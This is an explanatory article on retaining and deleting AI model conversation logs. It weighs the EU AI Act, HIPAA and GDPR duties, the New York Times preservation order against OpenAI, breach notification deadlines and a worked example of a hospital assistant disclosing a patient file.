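The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organization using the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft keeps some audit records for 180 days, which would be slightly too short, since six months is 181 to 184 days.

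None of the three articles mentions the text of prompts or answers, so an organization could probably comply by keeping a log of events and still be unable to tell what its assistant disclosed.

The duties are also not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 without changing the wording of the three articles:

| System | Date the logging duties start |
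|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Many of the assistants in this field will never fall under these articles, because an ordinary office assistant doesn't become high-risk just by being able to read sensitive files.

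The HIPAA Security Rule, part of US health privacy law, already requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system containing electronic patient information, which includes an assistant that reads patient files. They must also review audit logs and access reports regularly. Like the AI Act, the rule doesn't explicitly require anyone to save the assistant's answers. It sets a six-year retention period for required documentation but doesn't specify whether raw logs count, so a cautious hospital might keep them for six years.

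### Limits on keeping text

By contrast, the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for the data requires. The principle covers both the employee who typed a prompt and anyone named in the answer. It doesn't set a number of days, so the organization has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

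Investigating leaks is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that records might be needed one day would be a weak justification for keeping every conversation forever. An organization could instead base the retention period on how long its past incidents took to come to light. Too short a period can lose evidence. The Copilot Chat fault CW1226324 dated back to at least 21 January 2026, but most customers could have learned of it only in mid-February. A company that deleted text after 30 days would have had only a few days left to save the earliest answers.

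Some companies go further and sign a zero-retention contract, under which the model's provider discards each prompt and reply after sending the reply. The provider then has no archive that could leak, but investigators can't request a second copy of the conversation from it. The customer can still log the conversation in its own systems. The contract binds only the provider that signed it, so a company that reached the same model through an intermediary like 302.ai would need to check what the intermediary stored.

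### The New York Times order

A court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) notes that the order also covered temporary chats and answers to paying software customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

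According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge behind the order wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. The same concern applies to leak investigations, because an employee who has used an assistant to find out a colleague's salary has a reason to delete the conversation. An auditor who samples only the chats that users didn't delete may underestimate the leak rate.

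The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from saving new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, though MLex reports that this excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of certain agreed accounts.

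Later that month, OpenAI updated *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) to object that the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by autumn, but OpenAI might still have had it.

### When a leak becomes a reportable breach

A leak through conversation can trigger the same reporting duties as a break-in. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as unauthorized disclosure of personal data or unauthorized access to it, and the definition doesn't require an outside attacker. The US health breach rule covers any access, use or disclosure of patient information that violates HIPAA's privacy rules and compromises the information.

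| | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | US health breach rule |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 60 days of discovery for 500 or more people; for fewer, within 60 days of the end of that calendar year |
| Telling the people affected | Without undue delay, if a high risk is likely | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
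| Who has to show that the risk is low | The organization | The organization |

Under the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when an organization becomes aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators, considers an organization aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation before that point. If a hospital becomes reasonably certain at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, it has until 3 p.m. on Friday to report. The full investigation will rarely be finished by then, so Article 33 lets the hospital report what it knows and send the rest later.

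In the US, the reporting period starts on the first day that the organization knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital that collects logs but never reads them could therefore miss the deadline for a leak it hasn't noticed.

The EU may loosen its 72-hour rule, which stands until a new law passes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only when a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. But talks can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

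### One patient file and no saved answer

Suppose a hospital's assistant summarizes a patient's file for a billing clerk who has no need to see it. The audit log shows that the assistant opened the file at 10:14 on behalf of the clerk's account. The hospital doesn't keep prompts or answers.

Under the US rule, the hospital has to presume that a breach occurred unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. The rule lists four factors that the assessment must include:

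| Factor | What the hospital can show |
|---|---|
| The type of information | The file contains a name and diagnoses, and the hospital can't rule out that the answer included them |
| Who received it | An employee with a duty of confidentiality, which helps the hospital's case |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | The assistant opened the file, but the log doesn't show what the clerk read |
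| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The clerk can promise in writing that she hasn't kept the information or passed it on |

Two of the factors help the hospital, and in some cases they might be enough. An investigation of the third could have cleared the hospital, but the evidence is gone. Notifying the patient is probably safer, and the rule lets the hospital do so without completing the assessment.

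The missing prompt also matters because the rule has an exception for an employee who sees information unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of her authority, provided that nobody then misuses it. The exception might apply if the clerk asked for unpaid invoices and the assistant included a diagnosis, but it wouldn't if she asked about her neighbor's illness. The log entry could look identical in both cases, so the hospital would have to rely on what she remembers or is willing to admit.

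In the EU, the hospital would have to report to the regulator unless it could show that the breach was unlikely to put the patient at risk. Under the Board's guidance, a breach can be less serious if the recipient is trustworthy, such as another department of the same organization, but health data is among the most sensitive kinds of data. Whether the hospital must also tell the patient could depend on facts not recorded in any log, such as whether the clerk is the new partner of the patient's former husband. Even if the hospital decides not to report, Article 33 requires it to record the facts of the breach, its effects and what the hospital did in response.

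The hospital could have settled much of this if it had saved the assistant's answer. If the assistant had replied only that the account was paid up, the hospital could have shown that no diagnosis reached the clerk. If the assistant had mentioned one prescription, the hospital could have told the patient that only the prescription was disclosed, instead of warning that the whole file might be involved. Deleting answers to protect patients can therefore lead to more notices, and more alarming ones.

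The log in this example at least included the file's name. If it hadn't, the hospital couldn't have treated the missing name as proof that nobody saw the file, particularly since some Copilot log entries omitted file names and Microsoft chose not to notify customers.

### What each compromise keeps and loses

Organizations can reduce the conflict without removing it.

| Measure | What an auditor still has | What the auditor loses |
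|---|---|---|
| Delete text after a short period, keep metadata longer | Who asked, when, and which files the assistant opened | The content of any leak found late |
| Sealed storage | The full text, if the right people agree to open it | Quick, routine searches for leaks |
| Hashes of answers | Proof that a copy found elsewhere matches the original exactly | The text itself, and any match with an edited copy |
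| Legal hold | All text from selected accounts that still exists when the hold starts | Whatever the system had already deleted |

Whether short retention works depends on how soon someone reviews the log. A hospital that reviews file access every week can probably manage with 30 days of text, because the assistant's answer will usually still be available when an entry looks suspicious. If the hospital reviewed access only once a year, it would find no text for most of the entries it questioned. More detailed metadata also helps. If the log identified the passage the assistant retrieved and the version of the document, the hospital could show that only the billing page had entered the model's input. But metadata needs protection too, since an entry showing that someone opened a patient's oncology file reveals something about the patient.

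Before the text expires, the organization can also run its detectors and keep only the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample lets people estimate the leak rate later, but it will rarely include the answer an investigator needs. The detectors will miss any kind of leak that nobody had anticipated.

In sealed storage, the organization encrypts the text, divides control of the key, for instance between the privacy officer and the head of security, and records each opening. An outsider who copied the archive, as could have happened at 302.ai, would get unreadable files if the key was kept elsewhere. Under both the GDPR and the US rule, proper encryption can also remove the duty to notify the people affected. The storage limitation principle still applies to sealed text, and a court can order the organization to open it.

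Hashing is less private than it looks because, as with document fingerprints, anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess. Unless the hash uses a secret key, this is easy for a stock answer such as "The test was positive". In the patient example, a hash would help only if somebody produced a copy of the answer, such as text the clerk had pasted into an email.

Legal holds work best when they are narrow. The OpenAI order covered the output logs of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A hospital investigating one clerk can hold her conversations and the relevant versions of the patient's file while normal deletion continues for everyone else. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, which may cover such a hold while a dispute lasts. If the hospital uses a saved answer to show that no breach occurred, it should copy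 the answer into the case file before the hold ends, because the US rule requires it to keep the documentation for that conclusion for six years.
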